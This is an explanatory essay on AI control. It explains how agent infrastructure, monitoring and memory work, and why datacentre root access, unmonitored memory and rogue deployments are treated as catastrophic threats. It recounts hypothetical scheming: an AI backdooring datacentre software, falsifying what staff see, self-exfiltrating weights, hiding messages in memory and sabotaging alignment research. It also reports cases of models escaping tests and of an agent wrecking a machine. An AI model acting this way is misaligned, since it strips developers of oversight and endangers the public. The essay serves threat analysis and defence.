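# Datacentre access and unmonitored memory as limits on what a misaligned AI can do or become

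## How a model runs in a datacentre and what it carries between sessions

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developer did not intend and would reject. AI safety researchers single out two kinds of access that would make such a system much more dangerous. One is control of the datacentre, the facility that houses the computers the model runs on. The other is unmonitored memory, which the model can write to but which no person or automated check capable of raising an alarm reads.

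The concern is mostly with agents, AI models that carry out a task by issuing commands and reacting to the results. Developers already rely on them heavily. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of the model Claude Mythos Preview, describes how the company uses that model widely for research, training and security work, some of it without frequent human involvement. An agent normally starts each job with no memory of earlier ones, has permission to use only certain files and tools, and works through channels that the developer monitors. Under those conditions, a bad aim that surfaces in one job has little chance to grow or do lasting damage. Datacentre access and unmonitored memory each remove part of that protection, and following a single task through the machines shows which part.

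### One coding task

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, the weights, until the model predicts text and follows instructions well. The finished weights are stored in a file, which takes up several terabytes for Claude Mythos Preview. Anyone who stole a copy of this file would have the model. A company can run many copies of the model at once, and each running copy, working on one task or conversation, is called an instance.

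When an engineer asks a coding agent to repair a program that fails its tests, the agent runs on more than one machine. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems nobody can fully trust, distinguishes three in *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research*: a scaffold server, an inference server and an execution server.

The request goes first to the scaffold, an ordinary program that gives the model its tools and keeps track of the task (OpenAI and Anthropic call it a harness). The scaffold assembles a prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists the contents of the prompt for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent: standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, and finally the engineer's request. Each message has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give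 it, and the system's instructions rank above the user's.

The scaffold sends this prompt to the inference server, the machine and software that run the weights and return the model's output. The output is text containing either a final answer or a request to use a tool, in this case a command that runs the failing tests. The model cannot run the command itself, so the scaffold reads the request and, if the command is permitted, passes it to the execution server. This server should be a sandbox, a closed-off environment with few files and restricted network access. It runs the tests and returns the results to the scaffold, which adds them to the prompt and queries the model again.

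An agent may repeat this loop hundreds of times. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the engineer instead of requesting another tool. Bolin points out that Codex resends the entire history at every step, so the inference server does not have to store the conversation. The server does cache earlier computation to save money, but the cache only helps when a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as an old one, so it gives the model no information that isn't already in the prompt.

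Redwood Research sees the moment between a model requesting a command and the scaffold executing it as the natural place for a safety check. The scaffold can ask a weaker but more trusted model whether the command looks safe, and then run it, hold it for a human to review or discard it. Checks can also run closer to the model. OpenAI runs safety checks in parallel with inference, according to ByteByteGo's *How ChatGPT Optimizes its Agent Loop*, which draws on interviews with OpenAI engineers.

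The scaffold writes a log throughout the run. In the hosted service that Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes, the log is kept outside both the scaffold and the sandbox, and programs can add entries but not remove them. If the scaffold crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* notes that an investigator can reconstruct the whole run from the log, because it holds every model call, tool call and result.

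Transcripts still have to be reviewed, and in April 2026 Anthropic relied mainly on another Claude model to do this after the event. For most internal users, one monitor read every output that included written reasoning and came from the most common scaffolds. A second monitor also read the prompts, but it sampled only a quarter of the calls in which agents on those scaffolds took actions, and 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use. Researchers then reviewed around 50 runs a week by hand.

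### What root access would add

Everything in the example happens under ordinary permissions. Root access is administrator control of a computer, and it lets its holder read, change or hide anything on that computer. How useful root access is to a misaligned agent depends on which computer it applies to.

| Computer | Ordinary permissions | What root access adds |
|---|---|---|
| Execution server | Run commands and edit files inside the sandbox | Read every file on the machine, lift the sandbox's restrictions, alter any records stored there |
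| Scaffold server | Request tools and receive the results | Rewrite the instructions that instances receive, remove the check before each command |
| Inference server | Send a prompt and get text back | Copy the weights, or run them with no scaffold or monitor attached |
| Machine that stores the logs | Add entries, through the scaffold | Delete or rewrite entries |

The first row may amount to little when an agent runs on a private laptop. The inference happens in the developer's datacentre, next to the weights, but the commands run on the laptop. Redwood Research observes that such an agent is no better placed to steal the weights than any outside hacker. In 2024 Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, had an agent connect from a laptop to a desktop computer, using an account with administrator rights on the desktop. Slashdot's *AI Agent Promotes Itself To Sysadmin, Trashes Boot Sequence* recounts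 how the agent used its full control of the desktop and broke the machine's start-up. That control did not extend to the servers that ran the model.

Agents that work inside an AI company can be closer to the model's weights, because some research requires a copy on the execution server itself. Root access to that server is then far more valuable. Redwood Research recommends routing the agent's queries through the shared inference server wherever possible, since the developer can put any monitoring on that server but has much less control over a copy that the agent holds. Agents at such a company also write the software for all these machines. Even without root access, an agent can propose a change to the scaffold's code, and if a reviewer accepts it, the change will run on a server that the agent cannot log in to.

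Developers do not always keep the machines separate. Anthropic at first put the scaffold, log and sandbox of its hosted agents into one container, an isolated software environment, so the agent's code ran alongside credentials for other services. An attacker who planted instructions in a document needed only to get the model to read its own environment to steal the credentials, and could then use them to start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic could have issued credentials with less access, but judged that this would mean guessing what an increasingly capable model could not do with them. It instead moved the credentials to a vault that the sandbox cannot reach.

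### What survives the session

The engineer's task leaves the weights unchanged. The context, meaning all the text available to the model during the work, disappears when the session ends. Whatever carries over must therefore be in external memory, which is anything outside the weights that one session can write and a later one can read.

The shortest-lived kind of memory appears before a session ends. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long task exceeds that limit. Compaction replaces the session's history with a summary so the agent can continue. Anthropic describes the result as "high-fidelity", but the engineers behind its hosted agents concede that any such summary involves irreversible choices about what to keep, because nobody can know which details later steps will need. A complete log may still exist elsewhere, but the agent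 works from the summary, so a mistaken assumption in the summary can affect the rest of the work even when the log contains the correct information.

Some summaries are plain text that anyone can check. Codex used to ask the model for a written summary, but Bolin explains that OpenAI's server now returns a list that includes an encrypted item preserving the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. Users cannot read that item, and Bolin does not say whether it would make sense to a person at OpenAI after decryption.

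Memory files last beyond a single session. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two kinds for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People write instruction files, with rules such as which tests to run before submitting code. Claude writes the other kind, recording debugging insights or the user's preferences, and this feature is on by default. Each new session on the same project loads the first 200 lines of these notes, or the first 25 kilobytes. The notes are ordinary text on the user's disk, and anyone can open them. But because the feature saves users from writing notes, it probably doesn't encourage many of them to read everything Claude records.

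Shared work also serves as memory, even if nobody intended it to. An instance can leave a comment in the repaired program, a message in the company's chat or an entry in its internal wiki, and any later instance that opens it will see it. People also read these as part of their normal work, so this is the most closely watched kind of memory, at least while people still read most of the code.

Databases are harder to judge. Many store vectors, long lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage, so that an agent can search for related material. If the vectors only index a collection of notes, a person can still read the notes. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* also considers a memory bank of neural activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text, which would leave no original wording to read. Redwood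 would prefer developers to keep memory in text, but doubts that they will if numerical memory works better. It also warns that models might hide messages even in ordinary-looking text.

Weights can also serve as a slower kind of memory. A developer could retrain a model every few days on recent code, conversations and events, and later instances would know this material without looking it up. People could inspect the training text, but they could not tell from the new weights what the model had learned from it. Redwood Research adds that retraining does not work as memory when human ratings determine which behaviour it reinforces, because an instance then has no intended way to pass information to its successors.

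### Misalignment, drift and scheming

These channels matter because an agent's aims can differ from its assignment in more than one way, which is broadly called misalignment. For example, a model that has learned in training to cheat on tests might "repair" the engineer's program by making it return the answers the tests expect, without fixing the fault. The engineer would reject this repair, but the model need not have any plan beyond the task, and anyone who reads the code can see the cheat.

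Goal drift is a gradual move away from the assigned goal during use, while the weights stay the same. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, study it in a simulated hedge fund. The agent's instructions are to maximise profit, and messages from stakeholders press it to cut emissions instead. An agent that starts by buying the most profitable stocks and, some quarters later, holds mostly low-emission ones has drifted. They measure this as

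drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M) / T

where A is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, M the money in stocks that serve the opposing one, and T the total budget. The score is 0 for perfect adherence and 1 for complete reversal. An agent with three quarters of its budget in the right stocks and a quarter in the wrong ones scores 0.25.

Scheming is hiding misaligned aims from developers in order to pursue them later. A scheming agent might fix the engineer's program properly, pass review, and slip a weakness into the company's access controls for a future model to exploit. Anthropic lists a closely related problem, deceptive alignment, in which a model deliberately produces harmless-looking work during training while its misaligned reasoning goes undetected. Drift requires no concealment, and a drifting agent may describe its new priorities openly. A schemer has to hide its aims for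 as long as its plan takes, and if the plan outlasts the session, external memory or the weights must carry it.

### Two limits

An agent's permissions limit what it can do, and how far it can change over time depends on the state it carries between sessions. If an instance comes across some unusual text during the repair job and adopts a misaligned aim as a result, the next instance still starts from the original weights and the developer's instructions. The aim ends with the first session unless the first instance left a trace of it where another instance would read it.

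Software enforces limits on access and memory differently. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, a permission setting blocks a forbidden command whatever the model decides, while memory files only add to what the model reads. A bad note therefore cannot give an agent new permissions, but it can change how the agent uses the ones it has. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes an experiment that loosened both limits. The agents ran on isolated virtual machines, some with administrator rights. They kept long-term notes and daily logs, received a prompt to save important information before each compaction of their context, and could edit the files containing their own operating instructions. They could also schedule work for themselves, but they seldom did and mostly waited for instructions from people.

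Each limit holds only to the extent that someone would notice a breach. Claude Mythos Preview has no permission to manage access controls, but Anthropic says restricted permissions alone cannot rule out any of the six routes to serious harm it examined. Anthropic also acknowledges that sandbox configuration errors might sometimes let a model this capable escape. After such an escape, only the monitoring that the model had not evaded would protect the developer.

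The limit on memory has the same weakness, and Anthropic has tested it. Researchers trained a model to insert bugs into code, but only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. Their alignment audit, which consisted of tests and probing conversations, failed to detect the problem, even though they had not trained the model to deny the behaviour. Such a model will not misbehave during an audit unless the audit recreates the right history in the memory file. The monitoring system, which checks what instances do, caught the bugs.

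## Why seizing the datacentre is the standard example of a catastrophic action

Root access is most valuable on the servers that hold the weights. Buck Shlegeris's short 2022 essay, *The prototypical catastrophic AI action is getting root access to its datacenter*, uses a story to argue that an AI gaining root access there is the clearest example of something developers must not let happen even once.

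In the story, an AI has become powerful and very useful, though it still relies on people for some of the thinking. It writes some of the software for the datacentre where it runs, and it slips in a backdoor that gives it root access to every computer there. It can then intercept the commands that staff send to the machines and alter the responses they see. The staff suspect nothing and keep improving the AI with help from other AIs. After a month it is strong enough to act openly, and it takes physical control of its datacentres and builds factories. Shlegeris thinks that if AI does kill everyone, it probably happens at this point.

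Shlegeris believes the idea of tampering with what staff see came from Carl Shulman, another AI risk researcher. The essay became a common reference in AI control, the field that looks for ways to stop AIs from causing disasters even when they try to get around their safeguards. Writers on control were still linking to it in 2024, and Shlegeris has said he refers to the point constantly. He gives no evidence that events would follow this particular course. His argument is about the backdoor, because every later step depends on it.

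### Unacceptable even if very rare

Shlegeris calls an action "catastrophic" if it would be unacceptable even when it happens very rarely and the AI does what its developer wants the rest of the time. Most bad behaviour isn't catastrophic in this sense. For example, if a coding agent cheats on one test in a thousand, the developer loses some work, finds the pattern and retrains the model.

A single backdoor in the datacentre's software may leave the developer no chance to retrain the agent that wrote it. Suppose an agent submits 100,000 code changes a year, and each has an independent one-in-100,000 chance of containing such a backdoor. The agent would look nearly perfect on any measure of average performance, but the chance of at least one backdoor would be about 63%.

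Shlegeris took the underlying distinction from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who proposed in 2021 to split the alignment problem in two. In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Only the AI's average behaviour matters then, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. He makes this precise by limiting how much worse the AI may do, in total, than an aligned one:

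total loss ≤ C × ρ × k × √T

Here T is the number of decisions the AI makes, ρ is the most that any one decision can change how well things turn out, k is the delay before training catches up with the AI's latest decisions, and C is a constant. Because of the square root, an AI that makes 100 times as many decisions may lose only ten times as much, so its average loss per decision falls to a tenth. Mistakes made while the AI is still learning become a small part of the whole if ρ × k, the damage it can do before retraining, was small to begin with.

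Christiano argues that in such a setting, the developer mainly needs a good way to score the AI's decisions. Nobody has to foresee every odd situation, because training on those that arise will correct the AI in time. The mathematical guarantee covers only learning problems simpler than those neural networks pose. For neural networks, Christiano relies on informal reasoning and on experiments that he found broadly consistent with it.

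This calculation fails if an AI seizes the datacentre. Christiano adds up the losses one decision at a time, measuring each as if the AI behaved perfectly from then on. By that measure, a backdoor might count as almost no loss, since a well-behaved AI would report it the next day. The harm comes from the developer losing the power to make the AI behave well. Any retraining would have to run on machines that the AI now controls, so the correction may never arrive, and k has no upper limit. Christiano's requirement for a low-stakes world is that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people, but root access to the datacentre could let an AI do both.

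Christiano called the other half of the problem "handling catastrophes" and said he did not quite know how to formulate it. Shlegeris, who has some reservations about the split, assumes for this half that developers have a detector that can identify whether any proposed action is catastrophic, but that each check takes a lot of resources. The developers must ensure that the AI never does anything the detector would flag.

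Shlegeris reports that some people find this set-up confusing, because if the AI could take over the world in a single action and the detector is reliable, developers could ask it for a few actions powerful enough to save the world and check each one first. He answers that the AI in his story has no such powers. It works in a place where a few small changes could make people lose much of their control. It must eventually be able to defend its datacentre and suppress opposition, but it can build that ability over many actions as long as nobody knows what is happening on the servers.

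A commenter on the essay made clear that the detector is a generous assumption. Reviewers who did not write the code may find a backdoor very hard to spot, and may only be able to warn that there is probably one somewhere, but anyone who already knows where it is can demonstrate it fairly easily. The commenter therefore wanted AI reviewers that could draw on the knowledge of the model that wrote the code. Human reviewers alone would not be enough if AIs were producing software and improving themselves very fast. A developer could refuse to use AI-written software in the datacentre, but the commenter thought the datacentre would then be less efficient and perhaps easy for outside attackers with their own AIs to break into.

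### Taking over what already exists

Shlegeris calls the takeover "zero-sum". Stealing a computer transfers value without creating any, and the AI in his story gains power the same way. Its developer has already paid for the chips and electricity and hired the researchers whose work will continue to make the AI stronger. One reader remarked that this is not quite the usual meaning of zero-sum, and took Shlegeris to mean that the AI takes control of much of the world's existing capacity without first having to add to it.

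He contrasts this with a story in which an AI works out how to build molecular nanotechnology, machines engineered at the scale of molecules. It pays someone online to make and mix the first ingredients, and soon controls tiny robots. That AI must solve an unsolved scientific problem, get a physical design right with few chances to test it, and depend on a stranger to carry out the work.

An AI would not need to discover anything new to plant a backdoor, because people have planted them before. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of Ken Thompson, a programmer who gave himself a hidden way to control computers running UNIX, a widely used operating system. Thompson had helped create UNIX, so he was already writing code that other people would install and trust. A coding agent inside an AI company is in a similar position.

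Developers also teach these skills on purpose. The commenter who doubted the detector observed in the same discussion that companies routinely train large models on code, partly because automatic tests can score the results cheaply and immediately. The commenter also thought attackers have the advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to find and repair every flaw an attacker might use. All this supports Shlegeris's claim that an AI could take over the datacentre well before it could invent nanotechnology.

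Shlegeris describes the catastrophic action as relatively easy, but this is less convincing for the month after the backdoor is planted. During that month, the AI in his story must also deceive a large technical staff while they study training runs, compare results and repair faults. Its false information has to be consistent from one person to the next and match whatever the AI cannot alter, such as the electricity bill or copies of records at another site. This might well take more skill than planting the backdoor, and Shlegeris does not explain how the AI would do it.

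The AI could not skip this stage, because people who learned of the takeover could still respond. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) advises responders to target the infrastructure an out-of-control AI runs on, including datacentres. They don't have to destroy the AI if they can stop it from operating freely. Staff who have lost administrator control can still switch off the power, at least until the AI controls the building. An AI that had only just seized the servers would therefore be very vulnerable if anyone noticed. It would have an advantage, though, because staff would look for signs of trouble mainly on the machines it controls.

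### Habryka's objections

Much of the discussion beneath the essay was between Shlegeris and Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. Shlegeris later added a note recommending the exchange.

Habryka found the focus on the AI's own datacentre too narrow. An AI could instead break into an unrelated server, or persuade a stranger to buy computing power for it. It could talk a researcher into giving it a larger share of the existing datacentre, or threaten someone who had resources to give. He expected an AI to choose the plan people were least likely to detect.

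Shlegeris accepted almost all of these possibilities and said they fitted his point. In each, the AI takes something that belongs to others and puts it where people cannot observe or interfere. He suggested that a clearer title might have been "AI catastrophic actions are mostly not pivotal acts" (a pivotal act is a single step powerful enough to decide the world's future). Habryka agreed that this distinction was important.

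The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, a newsletter from the summer of 2026, describes how models from both companies got out of internal tests and hacked other companies. These incidents make Habryka's list look realistic. Shlegeris's reply preserves his general point by making the datacentre one target among several. The case for singling it out then depends on how much more an AI could do with it than with a few stolen servers.

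Another comment questioned whether the AI would need to take anything. It might trade for computing power instead, and internet access would probably be easier to get than root access. Shlegeris replied that this depends on whose resources the AI trades. If it spends its creators' money on computers elsewhere, the creators lose what it gains. If it invented something worth ten trillion dollars and bought computers with the proceeds, the plan would be less zero-sum, but he expected AIs to misuse their creators' money first.

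An AI could also gain computing power without theft or a great invention, by doing ordinary programming work and renting computers with the money. This needs no large advance in skill, because coding agents already do work that companies pay for. The AI would probably take a very long time to earn a datacentre's worth of computing power, and seizing one would still be much faster. But its first step out of its developer's control might not be zero-sum.

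The AI might also have human help. One reader thought an employee could be more likely to install the backdoor than the AI acting alone. The employee might want unauthorised use of the AI, or might be working for another country. With this help, the AI would need even less skill than in Shlegeris's story.

Habryka also doubted that the AI would have to break in. He thought the most likely catastrophe was that the most reckless developer would give its AI something close to root access and put it in charge of its own training. People would keep giving the AI resources with almost no safeguards unless it openly signalled hostile plans. Habryka hoped developers would try harder, and thought they could, but he expected them to fail at this earlier stage. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives his view some support. It reports that failures up to partial system takeover have come to light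 as agents receive more access, citing the *Agents of Chaos* experiment, in which some agents had administrator rights from the start.

Shlegeris's answer to this depends on an assumption he stated later in the exchange. He was interested in the catastrophes that remain once developers have solved "scalable oversight", meaning they can reliably judge an AI's work even when it is too difficult for people to assess unaided. A company that puts an AI in charge of its own training with almost no safeguards is far from solving this. A careful developer can therefore use Shlegeris's argument to decide what to guard against, but Habryka may still be right about careless developers. An AI that is given root access can do everything that one with stolen access can, although its developer at least knows about the access and may be able to withdraw it in time.

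Habryka's broadest objection was that Shlegeris had picked the easy part of the problem. Developers might prevent every datacentre takeover and still build AIs much smarter than people, which could kill nearly everyone with a bioweapon, nuclear weapons or nanotechnology. Habryka thought the hard part was stopping further AI development without building a system capable of killing nearly everyone. He agreed that developers had to solve the datacentre problem first, and he expected most possible futures to end in disaster at that stage or earlier. But he expected most of the rest to end badly too, so he did not think seizing the datacentre should be the standard example of a catastrophic action.

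Shlegeris apologised for the confusion over "catastrophic" and explained again why he expected little of the risk from rare catastrophic actions to come from feats as powerful as inventing nanotechnology in a single action. If people still had control of an AI that could do this, they would need to supervise only a few of its actions before it had done enough to save the world, so they could supervise each one very closely. He expected more of the risk to come from less impressive actions, such as code changes, which an AI performs too often for people to check each one that closely.

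This reply works only if the overseers can tell whether a plan from a mind much better than their own would save the world or only appear to. Habryka's worry is largely that they could not. Shlegeris assumes that they can, so his reply clarifies his own claim but does not reduce the later danger.

The two positions are compatible if one stage leads to the other. *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems*, an essay from 2024, attributes most of the direct risk of takeover to models smarter than people, but suggests that much of the root cause may lie with models at roughly human level. Similarly, in Shlegeris's story, the AI that plants the backdoor could not defend a datacentre against an army, but it becomes able to over the following month because people are improving it without knowing who controls their machines. If a takeover would begin this way, protecting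 the datacentre from today's models would also help against much smarter ones, although it could not be the only protection.

### Escaping from the datacentre

About a year after the essay appeared, Shlegeris wrote that he still mostly stood by it, but that an AI escaping from its datacentre seemed about as likely as one taking control of it. He sometimes calls these "escaping out of the datacenter" and "escaping into the datacenter". He has also said he wishes he had named both as the prototypical catastrophes.

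Much of Habryka's first objection still applies after the amendment, because an escaped AI must find other computers to run on. The amendment does not affect the argument about skill, since copying a file of weights to another computer requires no more invention than planting a backdoor. Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control* argues that a model running inside the company's datacentre with its safeguards disabled can be substantially worse than one that has stolen its weights and left.

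Both versions still involve a decisive step that a good enough detector could catch. Christiano warned that people could lose control without any such step. He imagined a world so full of safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. If people there did not understand what the AIs were doing, the AIs could still do enormous damage through many small changes for the worse. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a similar future, in which people gradually hand control to groups of AIs that begin to behave in unintended ways only years or decades later. A reader who reviewed Christiano's essay some years later considered this "low-stakes" problem mostly solved, but cited no specific results. If that reader is wrong, a developer could keep every AI out of the datacentre's controls and still lose control slowly, through decisions that no detector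 of catastrophic actions would reject.

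## What a model gains by running unwatched inside the datacentre

Shlegeris has since placed the takeover in his story in a broader category, rogue deployments. His 2024 piece for Redwood Research, *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, defines these as any deployment of a model without the developer's safety measures, which normally cover every use of the model, including use by the developer's own staff. An AI could start one by hacking its datacentre and running itself there while hiding this from its creators, or by copying its weights to outside servers that nobody monitors, which researchers call self-exfiltration. In his third example, someone steals the model and runs it in their own datacentre, which requires no planning by the AI.

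### Catastrophes with and without a rogue deployment

Shlegeris uses "catastrophe" more narrowly here than he did in 2022. He reserves it for the final harm, such as an AI or a hostile group amassing power, starting a war or launching nuclear weapons. He calls a rogue deployment an instrumental catastrophe because it takes the situation out of the developer's control and makes the final harm likely.

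Some catastrophes can happen without the AI ever running unwatched. The safety measures stay in place throughout but fail to reveal the danger in time. For example, a model that writes intelligence analyses for the CIA might introduce carefully chosen errors that lead the agency to recommend a foolish war. In other catastrophes, something goes wrong while the measures are in place and leads to a rogue deployment, in which the AI causes the harm with no safeguards to stop it.

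Shlegeris thinks a scheming AI inside a company would quite likely choose a rogue deployment, because starting one is much easier than causing a catastrophe. Gaining enough wealth, weapons or influence to matter globally is hard for anyone. An AI that was not vastly more intelligent than people would need many actions to do it, and under normal monitoring someone could notice each one. Starting a rogue deployment might take an agent about twenty lines of simple code. The agent could then do the long, suspicious part of the work unobserved.

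The twenty lines are enough only if the agent already has access to the weights. Shlegeris accepts that the danger depends on this access, and says it is probably a big problem if AIs do a lot of research with direct access to their own weights.

People could also start a rogue deployment. A company's leaders might start one to get the model's help in a power struggle. Hackers who broke in but could not get the weights out could run the model inside the datacentre and use it remotely, which would give them most of the benefits of stealing it. An employee might skip a safety step out of laziness, and a misaligned model would then be running without safeguards even though it had done nothing to remove them.

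### What the datacentre offers

Companies already give some internal AI systems valuable permissions. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) lists several that outside customers never receive, including reading private code, writing experimental code and launching training runs. Internal systems may also work with one another under very little human oversight. Customers, by contrast, use a model through a fixed interface that meters and logs their requests.

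Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, is most worried about a rogue deployment that goes well beyond these permissions. In his worst case, the AI uses a large share of the company's computing power and can tamper with any code running in the datacentre. He calls this an AI infesting the datacentre and links it to Shlegeris's argument about root access. Greenblatt thinks that an AI that could use 25% of the computing power and interfere with any job without being caught would effectively control the company's core operations.

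An AI could use the computing power to do its own AI research, design new biological weapons, prepare cyberattacks or plan how to gain more power. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Greenblatt added that vastly superhuman AIs might develop nanotechnology this way even if their developer had forbidden it.

The AI could also influence other models. Greenblatt suggests that AIs might put backdoors in future training runs so that the next models are aligned with them instead of with the developer. The effect could outlast the rogue deployment, because staff who discovered the deployment and shut it down might keep using a model it had already corrupted.

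Staff rely on the same datacentre for their evidence about whether a model is safe. An AI with enough control could sabotage the results of alignment research, or change how the company's alignment techniques run. Greenblatt says people might be wrong even about which code had run. In the takeover story he considers perhaps the most plausible, AIs would use this kind of deception to stay safe and wait. They would produce real benefits, such as cures for diseases, while people kept building computers and robots for them. They would act openly only if people became an obstacle, which might not happen for a very long time.

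Access to the weights lets an AI start more copies of itself whenever it finds more chips. It could also retrain those copies to remove their safety training. Shlegeris expects this to happen to a model that ends up on outside hardware. Inside the datacentre, the weights and the machines needed to retrain them are already in the same place.

### How many copies could run

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shlegeris said an AI hacking the datacentre is more worrying than one escaping from it because "that's where the compute is". He imagined a company with enough chips to run 100,000 copies of a very capable model, each working about 15 times as fast as a person. An escaped model would start with no money or chips and might run "10 or however many they can afford".

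Suppose a company has a cluster of 100,000 chips and each copy of its model needs eight. A rogue deployment using a quarter of the cluster has 25,000 chips and can run 3,125 copies. An escaped model has to rent its chips. If it has $1 million a month to spend and chips rent for $2 an hour, it can rent about 685 for the roughly 730 hours in a month, enough for 85 copies.

A price of $2 an hour was recently realistic for a long contract. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) puts one-year contracts for the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. By mid-October 2026, an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At these higher prices, the escaped model can run even fewer copies.

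| Where the copies run | Chips | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the company's cluster | 25,000 | 3,125 |
| Rented with $1 million a month, at $2.00 an hour | 685 | 85 |
| Rented with $1 million a month, at $2.74 an hour | 500 | 62 |
| Rented with $1 million a month, at $3.53 an hour | 388 | 48 |

At the October transaction price, the AI inside the datacentre can run about 50 times as many copies as the one outside. That ratio stays the same however many chips each copy needs, but it depends heavily on the escaped model's budget. The escaped model would need about $50 million a month to rent 25,000 chips at that price, and it might not find that many even with the money. SemiAnalysis reported that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of chip.

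Even 62 copies could do a lot of damage. If each worked 15 times as fast as a person, they would do roughly the work of 930 people. But 50 times as much thinking may not make the AI 50 times as dangerous. Greenblatt calls the value of intellectual work in a takeover a big source of disagreement, because an AI might also need weapons, factories or robots. The more these physical needs slow the AI down, the less it gains from thousands of extra copies.

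### Whether anyone would notice

Greenblatt imagines a hidden deployment that uses a quarter of a company's computing power. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he roughly guessed that OpenAI spent a quarter of its computing power on serving customers, half on experiments and a quarter on large training runs. A hidden deployment of that size at OpenAI would therefore use about as much computing power as serving all of its customers.

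Greenblatt thinks this is most plausible once AIs already do most AI research and development with little human help. People would then know much less about what each job was for. In a scenario Shlegeris described in his 80,000 Hours interview, about 1,000 research staff work alongside 100,000 copies of the model, or 100 fast-working copies for every person. The software may depend on code that another team of AIs wrote a month earlier and that no human programmer understands.

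Hiding so large an operation would also take very capable AIs. Greenblatt estimates that they would need to work independently about as well as AIs that could automate large parts of AI research. If so, AIs might become able to do it around the time people stop following the work closely. They might also be faster and better coordinated than people, and could perhaps act faster than people could check whether the company's records were consistent.

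Greenblatt, however, calls the viability of rogue internal deployments "quite unclear", whether AIs or people run them, and says that research by security experts could help a lot. He is more confident that they will be possible once AIs are far more intelligent than people, unless the company's defences are also superhuman. His 25% figure is an example of how bad things could get, and he does not estimate how likely an AI is to reach it.

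A rogue deployment could also start much smaller. Shlegeris's examples for Redwood Research range from an AI misusing the computing time allotted to one training job to an AI that controls most of a datacentre. He finds it plausible that an AI would begin with something like ten chips for one hour. That much computing costs $27.40 at the October transaction price and is one ten-thousandth of what the cluster in the illustration provides in an hour. The AI could still take thousands of unrestricted actions in that time, looking for a way to run for longer. At this stage, it could rent the same computing power cheaply elsewhere, so the main benefit of being inside the datacentre is what the AI can reach from there.

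### When escape could matter more

Greenblatt's list of priorities for Redwood Research puts preventing or catching rogue internal deployments first, getting useful work from AIs without sabotage second, and preventing other security failures, including self-exfiltration, third. An escaped AI would probably have far less computing power, and it would lose its privileged access to the company. Other organisations with similar models and more chips could then overtake it.

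Shlegeris also suspects that rogue internal deployments are the bigger problem, but mainly because he expects it to be easier to stop the weights from leaving. He notes that a company can shut down its own datacentre, though at great expense, but may not know where an escaped copy is running. Greenblatt's worst case is so severe largely because nobody has discovered the AI.

The order of Greenblatt's list depends partly on how much a developer is willing to do. He assumes a company willing to pause for about six months to reduce the risk from misaligned AI. For a less willing company, he would put getting useful work first, because preventing rogue internal deployments might be infeasible. This change does not imply that he considers the deployments less harmful.

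For a company likely to pause for more than five years, he might move self-exfiltration above getting useful work. An escaped AI could keep working during the pause, which might make pausing too dangerous for everyone else. An escape would change the outcome less if nobody was going to pause for long. He ranks rogue internal deployments above self-exfiltration in each of these versions of the list.

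Greenblatt describes several ways an escape could still be disastrous. Attack might be much easier than defence, so that even a few copies could kill many people. The AI might also ally with a government that had plenty of computing power but had failed to steal the model, which would remove the limit that rental prices impose in the illustration. But if the weights were already public or many groups had stolen them, one more escape would add less danger.

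An AI could escape and also keep running inside the datacentre. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Greenblatt imagined an escaped AI working with a copy still inside the company. It might even do its thinking on the company's chips while running other programs on servers elsewhere. This would give it both the datacentre's computing power and the freedom to act outside it.

### A few actions or many

Greenblatt calls a failure concentrated if an AI can cause something very bad with a few actions, perhaps during a single task. Redwood Research's *Notes on handling non-concentrated failures with AI control* defines non-concentrated failures as issues that arise from many problematic actions over a long period. Rogue deployments are mostly concentrated failures, while research sabotage is usually non-concentrated.

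Starting a rogue deployment can take only a few actions, because a company's security depends on certain rules always holding, such as the rule that every agent used internally is monitored. If an agent breaks the most important of these rules even once, very little may constrain what it does afterwards. Only an agent with internal or other privileged access could do this, but within a company it could happen during fairly routine work.

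An AI doing research usually can't do great harm with a single action. Hebbar's *Low-stakes Control* describes AIs that withhold their best ideas or put subtle bugs in experiments that make the results wrong. Hebbar thinks an AI would need a great many such actions to cause a catastrophe, though perhaps only hundreds. The next experiment may contradict a false result, and a person may think of the idea that the AI withheld. To convince a company that a dangerous model was safe, an AI would probably have to keep distorting the evidence for a long time.

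An AI is more likely to be caught the more bad actions it has to take. Suppose staff have a 1% chance of catching each bad action, independently of the others. An AI that needs three bad actions has about a 3% chance of getting caught, while one that needs 300 has about a 95% chance.

The calculation unrealistically treats every bad action as equally easy to recognise. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shlegeris said that attempts to do something drastic would be rare but probably very incriminating. If the whole safety team examined an attempt to hack the datacentre, they could see that it was deliberate. A bug in an experiment, however, might be an honest mistake, and staff could find dozens of them without suspecting sabotage.

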